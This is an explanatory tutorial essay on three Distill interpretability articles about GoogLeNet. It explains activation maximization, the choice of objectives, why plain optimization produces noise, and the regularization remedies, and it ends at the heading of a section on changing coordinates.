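# Distill's Feature Visualization, Building Blocks and Activation Atlas as introductory teaching texts

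## What are the three articles, and what does a reader need to know first?

Between November 2017 and March 2019, the online journal Distill published three interactive articles on what an image-recognition network has learned: *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert; *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues; and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), by Carter, Armstrong and colleagues. They belong to neural network interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes between its input and its answer. Engineers build such a network with millions of adjustable numbers, feed it labelled examples, and let an automatic procedure change the numbers until the answers come out right, so nobody writes the rules it follows. The network may then work very well, but its numbers come with no explanation,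 so the three articles turn some of them into pictures.

All three articles use the same network, GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented it as a 22-layer design that gained depth and width without a larger computing budget. It set a new best result in that year's ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest based on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest as covering hundreds of object categories and millions of images, with entrants from more than fifty institutions. GoogLeNet sorts images into 1,000 ImageNet classes, such as "snorkel" and "carbonara".

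*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* explains that it uses GoogLeNet because that network's neurons seemed unusually meaningful, for reasons not yet known. The articles therefore show a favourable case, and other networks may be harder to interpret.

### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is already a block of numbers, since each pixel has a value for red, one for green and one for blue. GoogLeNet passes this block through a series of layers. A layer is a step of arithmetic that takes in one block of numbers and puts out another. The articles concentrate on nine of them, from mixed3a to mixed5b. (Szegedy and colleagues counted 22 because each of the nine bundles several steps, and a few plainer layers come before and after.)

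Each layer consists of detectors. A detector takes a small patch of the block below it, multiplies each number in the patch by a weight set during training, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is a single number called the activation, which is large when the patch matches the pattern in the weights. The network applies the same detector to every patch of the image. Networks that work this way are called convolutional networks.

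*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* shows a layer's activations as a cube, a picture that works for all three articles. The x and y axes give the position in the image, and the z axis gives the detector. Each cell is a neuron, meaning one detector at one position. A flat sheet of cells with the same z is a channel, which is one detector at every position. A column of cells with the same x and y is an activation vector, which contains the activations of all the layer's detectors at that position. A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels has 100,352 neurons, but only 512 different detectors and 196 activation vectors.

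The authors use these words more loosely. Carter (2019), in a Google blog post also titled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, refers to layers with hundreds of neurons each, but these "neurons" are channels. Captions in *Feature Visualization* also often give a channel's number and call the channel a neuron.

Detectors in an early layer each cover a small patch of the photograph. Detectors in later layers cover more of it, because each combines the outputs of neighboring detectors in the layer before. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short notice of the first article, describes the progression across layers as edges, then textures, patterns, and finally parts of objects.

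After mixed5b the network condenses its last cube into 1,000 raw scores, one for each class. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax then turns them into probabilities. If s_k is the logit for class k, its probability is

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

where the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose there were only three classes, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities come to about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Now lower the second logit from 1 to −1 and leave the others alone. The first class rises to 84 percent, although the evidence for it has not changed at all. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that logits gave better pictures of a class than probabilities did, and this quirk of softmax is the standard explanation, though they were not certain that it is the right one.

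The remaining idea is the gradient. Any number that the network computes, such as one activation or the logit for "Labrador retriever", may change if the red value of one pixel rises slightly. The rate of that change is a slope. The gradient of the number with respect to the input is the list of these slopes, one for every value in the image, and software can compute the whole list in one backward pass through the network. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to adjust the weights. Making a synthetic image instead uses the gradient with respect to the input to adjust the image, while the weights stay fixed.

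### Two questions about the same cube

*Feature Visualization* divides interpretability research into two main threads. Feature visualization investigates what a part of a network responds to by generating a synthetic image that strongly activates that part. Attribution estimates which parts of a particular image, or of the network, were responsible for a particular output.

Suppose an image classifier has a channel that fires on floppy ears, and it is given a photograph of a Labrador. Feature visualization is how a researcher learns that the channel fires on floppy ears, and it doesn't require the photograph. Attribution addresses whether the ear in this photograph raised the "Labrador retriever" logit, and by how much. Neither result can be inferred from the other, because a channel with a clear, recognisable visualization can hardly affect the decision, and one that strongly affects it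 can have a visualization nobody can interpret.

The vocabulary can mislead beginners. *Feature Visualization* warns that the field had no standard terms in 2017, and that some researchers had even used "feature visualization" as a name for attribution. The most common attribution display, the saliency map, is a heat map over the pixels of a photograph, and a newcomer can easily mistake it for a picture of what the network has learned.

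### Where the method came from

The basic technique, activation maximization, is older than GoogLeNet. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They started from random pixels and repeatedly moved the image along the gradient of one unit's activation, rescaling it each time so that larger pixel values alone could not raise the activation. They used small networks and small images, either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12. They ran the procedure from nine random starting points and were surprised to find that most runs ended in roughly the same pattern, which suggested that a single picture could characterise a unit. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains at length why a single picture is often not enough for a unit in GoogLeNet.

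Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, applied a similar procedure to networks trained on photographs. They could turn noise into something like a banana, provided they also required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in natural images. Their generated images of dumbbells included muscular arms, and they suggested that the training images may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They also started from ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a chosen layer detected, so that clouds slowly became birds. Google soon released the code as DeepDream. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in a Google blog post also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, recall that it grew into a small art movement.

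### From one channel to a whole layer

Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published *Feature Visualization* on November 7, 2017. DeepDream had amplified a layer as a whole, but they wanted clear pictures of individual detectors. Their main finding was that remarkably simple methods produce good pictures and can draw every channel from mixed3a to mixed5b. Neurons work in combination, and a combination is a direction in the space of possible activations. Olah and his coauthors admitted that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

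Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan wrote that the earlier work did not show how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice. This second gap prompted *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published on March 6, 2018, by Olah, Satyanarayan, Ian Johnson, Shan Carter, Schubert, Katherine Ye and Mordvintsev. The article takes a single photograph, shows which channels fire at each layer, replaces each channel's number with a synthetic image, and uses attribution to trace how features such as the floppy ears affect the classification. The result is a set of interactive displays and a scheme for designing more, rather than a measurement. The article calls the displays speculative and has a section on how far to trust them.

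*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, published on March 6, 2019, starts from the problem that a display built around one photograph leaves out what the network does with all the others. Carter, Zan Armstrong, Schubert, Johnson and Olah wrote it; according to OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, Olah and Schubert were then at OpenAI and the other three at Google. The team ran a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet, kept one activation vector from each, and arranged the vectors on a plane with similar ones close together. They then divided the plane into small squares and drew a synthetic image for the average vector in each square. Their map of mixed4c has regions for animal heads, fur, water, text and people.

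Activation Atlas also describes an experiment based on its map. One of the pictures tied to "great white shark" looked like a baseball, so the researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top label changed to "great white shark". This is better evidence than a striking picture, because the label might not have changed.

The sequence of neuron, photograph and map simplifies the history. According to the contribution notes in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Mordvintsev was already building demonstrations in 2015 that combined synthetic images, activations and two-dimensional layouts.

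### A journal for explanations

Carter and Olah (2017) announced the journal *Distill* on March 20, 2017, in a post of the same name. Its backers included OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. Carter and Olah argued that notations, diagrams and explanations are part of science, and that researchers who made interactive ones had nowhere to publish them and got little academic credit. Nielsen (2017), in another launch post titled *Distill*, described a more ambitious ideal, an article that would let its users work directly with a machine learning model.

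All three articles are interactive. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, moving the cursor over a channel shows a heat map of where it fired on the photograph and a list of the classes it supports. Clicking leads to the related channels in the layers before and after. *Feature Visualization* (2017) lets readers add pairs of neurons together and see the combined image, and *Activation Atlas* (2019) lets them zoom around an atlas. The two later articles also come with notebooks, pages of code that run in a browser, so readers can reproduce the techniques with Lucid, the authors' open-source library.

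Much of the mathematics is in side notes, which keeps the main text readable. But a hurried reader will skip the note that gives the rule for computing attribution, and most displays in the 2018 article depend on that rule.

The most useful addition for a sceptical learner is Schubert's appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which shows every channel in the nine layers. The article's own figures are only a selection, hand-picked in one case according to the caption. According to the appendix's comments, mixed4c is the best place to start, some neurons from mixed4d onward react to several unrelated things, and most of the pictures in mixed5b are nonsensical collages.

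Readers can also look up the peer reviews, which Distill made public for everything it published. Reviewers had to judge how well an article communicated and whether the work had scientific integrity, including openness about its weaknesses. Editors could not take part in the review of their own papers. Because Olah and Carter had launched the journal, outside researchers stood in as editors for the three articles: Ian Goodfellow in 2017, Justin Gilmer in 2018 and Phillip Isola in 2019.

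According to its home page, Distill was active from 2016 to 2021 (a few articles preceded the official launch) and is now on indefinite hiatus. It accepts no submissions. The editors announced the pause on July 2, 2021, in *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021), citing burnout among volunteers, who had often spent fifty hours or more improving a single early submission. The editors had also stopped believing that a journal's name would make institutions take such work more seriously.

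### What the articles take for granted

*Feature Visualization* comes first and requires the most prior knowledge. It introduces its method by noting that networks are differentiable with respect to their inputs, which means little to a reader who hasn't learned about derivatives. It also uses the terms softmax, Fourier basis and strided convolution without defining them. A Fourier basis describes an image as a sum of waves, and a strided convolution skips positions as it moves across the image. A side note uses the Gram matrix, a table of how strongly pairs of channels fire together, and gives the formula but little explanation of its purpose.

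*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* explains what the input and output layers contain and introduces the cube. It assumes the reader already knows about gradients, and it only briefly introduces matrix factorization, a way of approximating a large table of numbers with a few recurring patterns. *Activation Atlas* (2019) is the gentlest of the three articles because it explains activations and convolutional networks in plain words before using them. But it relies on UMAP and t-SNE, two algorithms that flatten data with hundreds of dimensions onto a plane, and barely explains how they work. This is a real gap because the article's main exhibit is a map, and a reader needs to know which distances on it are meaningful.

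A newcomer may do best to look at the cube diagram in Building Blocks (2018) before starting Feature Visualization (2017). Feature Visualization uses programming notation, with a very short key, to list what one can visualize. It writes layer_n[x,y,z] for a neuron and layer_n[:,:,z] for a channel. This is easy to read with the cube in mind, because the colons mean "every position" and the second expression therefore picks out one whole sheet of the cube.

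## How does the 2017 article teach a reader to make an image that activates a neuron?

*Feature Visualization* introduces its method in two sentences and one figure. The method uses derivatives to change an image in small steps until it produces a chosen behaviour, such as a neuron firing. The figure shows one run for unit 11 of mixed4a, from random noise at step 0 to the images at steps 4, 48 and 2048.

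The article has no formula for the update. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the method, write it as

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε · ∂a/∂x_t

where x_t is the image after t steps, a is the activation of the chosen neuron, and ε is the step size, a small number that the researcher picks by trial. As a procedure it goes like this:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
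2. Run the image through the network and read off the neuron's activation.
3. Run the backward pass to get the gradient of that activation with respect to every pixel value.
4. Multiply the gradient by the step size and add the result to the image. Pixels with steep slopes change a lot, and pixels with flat slopes hardly change.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new image. Stop after a fixed number of rounds, or once the activation is high enough.

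The loop must recompute the gradient in every round because the slopes are accurate only near the current image. For the same reason, the procedure may reach only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve.

### A neuron with two pixels

Suppose a neuron receives only two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and has weights 3 and −1. If we ignore the step that replaces negative totals with zero, its activation is a = 3x₁ − x₂, and the gradient is (3, −1) for all pixel values.

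If the loop starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the first step adds (0.3, −0.1) to the image, and the activation rises from 0 to 3 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0. The second step adds the same amount again. After ten steps the image is (3, −1) and the activation is 10; after a thousand steps the image is (300, −100) and the activation is 1,000. The first step finds the right direction, and every later step only increases the contrast. There is no best image because more contrast always raises the activation.

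So the search needs a constraint. Erhan and colleagues fixed the overall length of the image, and noted that the best image for a linear unit is then proportional to its weights. With a length of 1, the toy neuron's best image is about (0.95, −0.32). Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, instead subtracted a penalty that grows with the pixel values. In the toy case the penalty is λ(x₁² + x₂²), and the best image is (3, −1)/(2λ), which has the same proportions. But if each pixel must stay between 0 and 1, as in an ordinary picture, the loop ends at (1, 0). All three images show that the neuron responds most when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark, but only the first two show how much each pixel matters. Even for this toy neuron, the picture depends partly on the constraint.

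In GoogLeNet, keeping the pixels within range is not enough, because the plain optimization loop mostly finds noise that happens to excite the neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn of "subtle challenges" just below the opening figure, but the section they point to comes after their discussions of objectives, diversity and combinations of neurons.

This order works well for a reader who wants the idea, since no technical details come between the two sentences and the first picture, but it is awkward for a reader who wants to try the method. *Feature Visualization* gives its settings in a note shortly before the conclusion. Unless the text says otherwise, the images come from 2,560 steps of Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each step to the size of recent gradients, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a set of remedies for noise. The opening caption mentions no exception, so a student who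 programs the two sentences as written will get a much worse image than the figure beside them, and may well go looking for a bug.

### Choosing what to maximize

The loop works for any single number the network computes from the image. *Feature Visualization* lists five such numbers, each suited to a different question. Their formulas use the coordinates of the cube, with n for the layer and k for the class.

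| Objective | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | layer_n[x,y,z] | What does this detector respond to at this position? |
| Channel | layer_n[:,:,z] | What does this detector respond to across the whole image? |
| Layer, or DeepDream | layer_n[:,:,:]² | What does this layer as a whole react to? |
| Class logit | pre_softmax[k] | What does the network count as evidence for this class? |
| Class probability | softmax[k] | What makes the network prefer this class to the others? |

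The formula for a channel refers to a whole grid of activations, but the loop needs one number, and the key beside the table doesn't explain how to get from one to the other. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used the same objective to make their images in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, and they took the average over all positions. The average increases wherever the pattern appears, so channel images tend to repeat one motif from edge to edge. The neuron objective affects only the patch of the image that the neuron covers.

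Most images in *Feature Visualization* use the channel objective. Its appendix recommends also trying the neuron objective from layer mixed4c on, where the patterns become complex. One of its examples from these layers is a neuron that responds to dogs on leashes.

The DeepDream formula squares each activation. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so a neuron with an activation of 10 has ten times the influence of an equally sensitive neuron with an activation of 1. The loop therefore strengthens whatever the layer already detects in the starting image, which is how DeepDream turned clouds into birds.

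Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say their list covers only a small part of the possible objectives. They also point to objectives from style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another, and from model inversion, which rebuilds an image from its activations to find out what the network kept and discarded.

### Logits or probabilities

The probability that the network assigns to a class can rise while the evidence for that class stays the same, so maximizing it may not produce a good picture of the class. In the earlier softmax example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.665. Raising its logit by 1 or lowering both of the others by 1 increases that probability to 0.844, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Only the first change adds evidence for the class. Similarly, an image could become a more probable Labrador just by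 looking less like every other breed.

Simonyan and colleagues gave this reason in 2013 for maximizing logits. They also tried probabilities, got images that were "not visually prominent", and took this as confirmation. It is weak confirmation, because the images would also be poor if probabilities were simply hard to maximize, and that is the alternative that Olah and his coauthors raise. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, had already worked out how it could happen. If s_k is the logit of class k and p_k its probability, then

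∂p_k/∂x = p_k · (∂s_k/∂x − Σ_j p_j ∂s_j/∂x)

The trouble is the p_k in front. A noise image gives most of the 1,000 classes a probability close to zero, so the whole gradient is close to zero and the image barely moves. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes that factor:

log p_k = s_k − log Σ_j exp(s_j)

The last term is called the LogSumExp of the logits. The gradient of log p_k is just the bracket from the formula above, and the same image maximizes both p_k and log p_k, because a logarithm rises whenever its argument does. In the example, 2 − 2.408 = −0.408, which is the logarithm of 0.665. (*Feature Visualization* speaks of optimizing "the LogSumExp of the logits", which is loose. Maximizing that term alone would favour no class in particular.)

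If vanishing gradients were the whole problem, this trick should have solved it, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found it no better than using raw probabilities. That counts somewhat against the alternative explanation, though they report it in one sentence, with no images or settings. If they used Adam here, as they did elsewhere, the trick may have had little to fix, since Adam already compensates for uniformly small gradients.

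Nguyen and colleagues had more success with log-probability when they used a second network, trained on real images, to keep the picture realistic. Olah and his coauthors agree that regularization this strong fixes the problem, whatever the cause. In *DAM*, Tan (2024) compared all three objectives on a classifier of 3D shapes, also using a learned model of realistic shapes. Log-probability scored highest on a combined quality measure, with 5.68 against 4.83 for probability and 4.01 for logits. However, the classifier recognised only 61.5 percent of the log-probability shapes as the intended class, compared with 99.0 percent of the logit shapes. This result may not carry over to photographs, or to the lighter regularization of the 2017 article.

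Texts still differ on whether to maximize logits or probabilities. The 2017 tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* uses log-probability with a penalty on large pixel values, and describes the results as mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, choose logits for the reason Simonyan and colleagues gave twelve years earlier.

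Part of the disagreement goes away once the two objectives are understood to show different things. An image optimized for a logit is a reasonable picture of what counts toward a class, but a learner shouldn't read it as a picture of what sets the class apart from others. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) shows the difference with attribution maps for a photograph of an elephant, whose three top classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for the three logits looked alike, since the same features are evidence for each kind. The maps for the probabilities differed, and they showed that the ears decided between the three. Synthetic images have the same limitation. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues warns that an image made for the "hartebeest" output is likely to excite "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look similar.

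### Why not search the photographs?

A much easier way to find out what activates a neuron is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones with the highest activations. Erhan and colleagues considered this in 2009 and saw two difficulties. Somebody has to decide how many photographs to keep and what they have in common. Also, only part of each photograph may have caused the activation, and it is hard to tell which part by looking. If a neuron responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, it could be detecting the bird or the branch.

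*Feature Visualization* argues for optimization mainly because it is supposed to separate what causes a neuron to fire from what merely tends to be present when it does. The two-pixel neuron shows how that can work. In a collection of photographs where both pixels always have the same brightness, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the top photograph is (1, 1), with an activation of 2. The neuron therefore seems to respond to two bright pixels. Optimization with each pixel kept between 0 and 1 ends at (1, 0), with an activation of 3. The second pixel was bright in the photograph only because the first one was, and its brightness lowered the activation.

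As evidence, *Feature Visualization* shows four units from mixed4a, each with the photographs that activate it most, a synthetic image, and a caption in the form of a question. The caption for unit 6 is "Baseball—or stripes?", and the choices in the other three are animal faces or snouts, clouds or fluffiness, and buildings or sky. The reader forms a guess from the photographs, then sees a synthetic image that suggests something narrower. This is very effective teaching because the reader makes the mistake before seeing the correction.

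The baseball example is weaker as evidence. The article doesn't test unit 6 on a baseball with the stitching erased or on a striped shirt, although either test would take minutes and produce a number. It also barely explains why the method should isolate causes. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explains, in discussing neurons that detect curves, that everything in the generated image is there because it made the neuron fire more.

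That reasoning shows only that the pattern in the image is enough to excite the unit. It doesn't rule out other patterns that would excite it too. The constraints also shape the picture, as they did with two pixels, so not everything in it comes from the neuron. Zimmermann and colleagues raise this objection and add that you learn little about the rest of a function from knowing where it peaks. In the imaginary collection, (1, 0) never occurs, and the activation on each photograph is twice the brightness of either pixel. The photographs would therefore be more useful for predicting the neuron's behaviour on that collection.

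Olah and colleagues no longer rely on synthetic images alone to make their case. For the curve detectors, these images are one of seven arguments, alongside photographs, artificial drawings of curves at many angles, rotated photographs and three kinds of evidence from the weights. Zhu and Cangelosi, however, repeat the original 2017 claim almost word for word. Zimmermann and colleagues tested that claim directly with human participants, who did not do substantially better with synthetic images than with photographs.

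The other argument in *Feature Visualization* is flexibility, which is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on what a person concludes from the picture. An objective can be anything, so the reader isn't limited to what a fixed collection of photographs contains. Olah and his coauthors mention asking how an image would have to change for a second neuron to fire as well, and following a feature while the network is still training. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues adds maximizing "impala" while minimizing "hartebeest" to bring out the difference between them, and studying a network whose training images are not available. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a network on images with the colour channels in the wrong order, to imitate a programming error that accuracy scores would be unlikely to reveal, and the synthetic images came out in the wrong colours.

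## Why does plain optimization produce noise, and what remedies does the article teach?

Plain optimization produces a speckled noise whose patterns change from one pixel to the next and look like nothing in a photograph. Such fine detail is called high-frequency, and gradual change across the whole picture is called low-frequency. *Feature Visualization* shows the problem in the first figure of its section "The Enemy of Feature Visualization", which follows channel 452 of mixed4b from step 1 to step 2,048. Readers can change the learning rate, but this doesn't help. A long run brings out some of what the channel detects, though the noise still dominates.

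This is good teaching, because a reader who has seen the plain method fail knows what each remedy is for. The later figures use the same channel, so the reader can also see what each remedy changes. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the images for frequency penalties use plain pixels, while those for random transformations use Fourier coordinates, which the article only explains afterwards.

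### How noise can excite a neuron

Speckle can raise a neuron's activation as much as a visible shape does. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. A shape that changes 100 inputs by 1, each in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the activation by 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1. Changing all 10,000 inputs by only 0.01 in the same way raises it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is also 1. The second change would be too faint to notice, but nothing in the objective favours the shape. Gradient ascent changes every input with a nonzero gradient, so it tends to produce the speckle.

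In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) maximized a classifier's class probabilities without regularization. They quickly got images that no person could recognise, but the network assigned them to the target class with more than 99.99 percent confidence.

*Feature Visualization* relates these images to adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a network give a wrong answer. The usual adversarial example starts from a photograph. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues mentions a slightly altered picture of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich". The survey calls images that start and end as noise "rubbish" or "fooling" examples instead. *Feature Visualization* uses "adversarial examples" for both kinds, which may confuse a learner who looks the term up elsewhere.

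*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that plain optimization still often produces high-frequency artifacts like those in adversarial examples, and it uses the random transformations from the 2017 article to suppress them.

### Checkerboards in the gradient

"We don't fully understand why these high frequency patterns form," Olah and his coauthors write, but they offer a partial explanation. Strided convolutions skip positions, and pooling condenses each small patch of activations into one number, usually the largest. Both operations put high frequencies into the gradient.

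*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) had explained how skipping positions causes this noise. Suppose a detector three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 each fall into two windows, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall into one. If all the weights are equal and every window matters equally, the backward pass gives the pixels inside the row slopes of 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. In two dimensions the unevenness multiplies, and some pixels get four times the slope of others, which creates a checkerboard unrelated to what the detector looks for. Several such layers can add checkerboards at several scales.

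Trained weights can make the pattern weaker or stronger. Choosing a width that the stride divides evenly removes the uneven overlap, but Odena and colleagues found that networks could still learn weights that cause similar artifacts.

Max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each patch, adds a less regular kind of noise. On the backward pass, the pixel with the largest value receives the whole slope, whereas averaging a patch of four would give each pixel a quarter of it.

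Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, tested this explanation on ResNet50, a newer image classifier. High frequencies in the gradient increased sharply at each max-pooling step. The same happened in an untrained network with random weights, and replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the effect. They saw a similar pattern in VGG16, an older design. This is good evidence that much of the gradient noise comes from the network's architecture rather than its training.

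Muzellec and colleagues also removed the high frequencies from the gradient and used the rest to predict how the network's output would change for nearby images. The predictions were almost as good as before, so they treat the high frequencies as noise. But they studied attribution, which uses the gradient at a photograph. Feature visualization follows the gradient for thousands of steps, and the resulting speckle does excite the neuron. The network's construction explains why each step contains fine patterns, but it doesn't fully explain why the network responds so strongly once they have built up. Filtering also helped less for a vision transformer, which lacks the same pooling steps, and Muzellec and colleagues suspect a different cause there.

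### A spectrum from noise to photographs

Every remedy adds an assumption about what an image should look like. *Feature Visualization* arranges the options on a spectrum from no constraint to dataset examples, with three families of regularization in between.

| Position | What limits the image | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | Only the range of pixel values | Noise that excites the neuron |
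| Frequency penalization | Neighbouring pixels should be similar | Soft or missing edges |
| Transformation robustness | The pattern must still work after small shifts, turns and changes of size | Missing detail that depends on exact position |
| Learned prior | A model of real images must find it plausible | Details that come from the model |
| Dataset examples | It must be a photograph in the collection | Features that only happen to occur together |

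With a weak constraint, the image shows whatever the network responds to, including things that will never appear in its inputs in practice. A stronger constraint makes the image look realistic, but part of the image may then come from the constraint itself. If a generator trained on photographs had produced the arms in the dumbbell images of 2015, it would be hard to tell whether the association between arms and dumbbells came from the classifier or the generator.

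The survey by Nguyen and colleagues puts the same idea into a formula. Leaving out a term for random noise, each step becomes

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε₁ · ∂log p(y|x_t)/∂x_t + ε₂ · ∂log p(x_t)/∂x_t

where p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to the chosen output y, and p(x) is a prior, a measure of how plausible the image is before anyone consults the network. The first gradient makes the image more convincing to the network and the second makes it more plausible as an image. Setting ε₂ to zero treats every possible image as equally plausible, and static vastly outnumbers pictures. The penalty on pixel values that Simonyan and colleagues used corresponds to a Gaussian prior, under which an image becomes less plausible as its pixels move away from the average. A prior that accepted only the photographs in a dataset would turn the search into a search of that dataset.

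Below the spectrum, *Feature Visualization* has a timeline of ten papers from 2009 to 2016, with a few words on each paper's method of regularization. This is probably the article's most useful figure for anyone who wants to read the older literature, because it shows that the papers were mostly attempts to solve one problem. A beginner could easily miss this, since the papers had different aims and used different networks.

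The single line is a simplification. It implies that a researcher picks one position, but many of the entries combine jitter with another technique. The order of the families also isn't based on measurements, and a heavy blur may well constrain an image more than a one-pixel shift.

### Penalizing high frequencies

The most direct remedy is to penalize fine detail. Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the optimization loop subtracts a multiple of it from the activation. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced this penalty to the field for the related task of rebuilding a photograph from a network's activations.

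In a row of five pixels, speckle with brightness 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has a total variation of 4, while a clean edge, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, has only 1. The penalty is therefore larger for noise, but it still applies to the edge. A smooth ramp, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, also scores 1. If we square the differences between neighboring pixels before adding them, the edge still scores 1 but the ramp falls to 0.25. Mahendran and Vedaldi used a higher power like this because the ordinary version left spikes in their images, and they accepted some loss of sharpness.

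Blurring the image a little after every step has a similar effect. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* describes blurring with a radius of 0.3 pixels, decaying all pixel values, and setting the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero. The timeline credits this paper with introducing blurring, but *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), by the same three researchers, attributes it to a 2015 paper led by Yosinski.

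*Feature Visualization* remarks that blurring is equivalent to a penalty in Fourier space, where an image is a sum of waves, even though blurring adds no term to the objective. The article gives no derivation, but it is short. A blur multiplies the strength c of each wave by a factor b, which is close to 1 for slow waves and smaller for fast ones. If we instead subtract the penalty (λ/2)c² from the objective and take a gradient step of size 1, the penalty reduces c to (1 − λ)c. Setting λ = 1 − b makes this equal to bc, the blurred strength, so blurring amounts to a penalty on squared strength that is heavier for faster waves.

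All these methods weaken real edges and textures along with the noise. To address this, Tyka used a bilateral filter in 2016, which preserves strong edges by averaging each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour. Feature Visualization calls the improvement slight.

### Shifting, turning and rescaling the image

Transformation robustness optimizes the average activation over many slightly altered copies of an image, rather than the activation on one image. In practice, the loop applies a new random shift, rotation or rescaling to the image before each step. Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced the random shift, called jitter, in 2015.

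Jitter works well against checkerboards because they stay fixed relative to the network's grid of positions. In the earlier row, the slopes alternate between 1 and 2. If the image moves by one pixel in half of the steps, each pixel gets each slope half the time, so they all average 1.5 and the checkerboard disappears. Odena and colleagues show the effect in DeepDream, which had severe artifacts when the network stayed at a fixed position and much milder ones when it moved at each step. An ear or a wheel survives small movements because the channel also detects it at neighbouring positions.

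*Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations seem very effective, especially when combined with a remedy for high frequencies. Transformations can't guarantee a natural image, however, because a pattern can keep its effect from many angles and still be adversarial. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), a later Distill article that shares all three authors, uses a similar method to paint textures on 3D objects, optimizing them from random viewpoints. It acknowledges that Athalye and colleagues had used much the same approach to make adversarial objects that fool networks in the real world.

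### Learning what images look like

The simpler remedies work mostly on small neighbourhoods of pixels. Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that images made with these remedies often lack an overall layout. A "bell pepper" image may contain several shiny green fragments and no complete pepper. The network may never have learned the shape of a whole pepper, or a search that changes one pixel at a time may have trouble assembling one, and a reader can't determine which from the picture alone.

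Learned priors replace these simple rules with a model trained on real images. The best-known version uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, the code, into an image. Nguyen and colleagues trained theirs partly as a GAN, in which a second network tries to tell the generated images from real ones and so pushes the generator toward realism. The code has 4,096 numbers. The loop leaves the pixels alone and adjusts the code h to maximize

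a(G(h)) − R(h)

where G(h) is the generated image, a is the activation and R is a penalty that keeps the code within its usual range. Since a change to the code changes many pixels together, the search can move a whole shape at once.

A second approach uses a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to restore corrupted data. Its corrections make an input more plausible, so they can replace the gradient of log p(x) in the earlier formula. Nguyen and colleagues later applied a denoising autoencoder to the generator's code, which made the images more varied. In a more modest approach from 2015, Wei and colleagues penalized patches that differed from their nearest match in a database of real patches.

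These methods give the most realistic images of the three families, but Olah and his coauthors warn that it may be unclear which parts of an image come from the network under study. Strong priors also bring back some of the limits of searching photographs. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues found that the generator's images had little variety and resembled the photographs that most strongly activated each neuron.

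The survey also has some evidence against the worry. The generator could make blurry images, cut-up images, and images with the colour channels in the wrong order, so it could draw at least some things that are rare in photographs. The prior is therefore less restrictive than a sceptic might expect, but this evidence can't show where a particular eye or leaf in an image came from. The generator also learned to rebuild images from the activations of CaffeNet, the network that most of the survey's examples investigate, and the survey notes that a prior may be biased toward one network.

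*Feature Visualization* uses no learned prior for its standard images. That was a sensible choice for an article about what a network has learned, but it makes the pictures stranger.

### Changing coordinates instead of the objective

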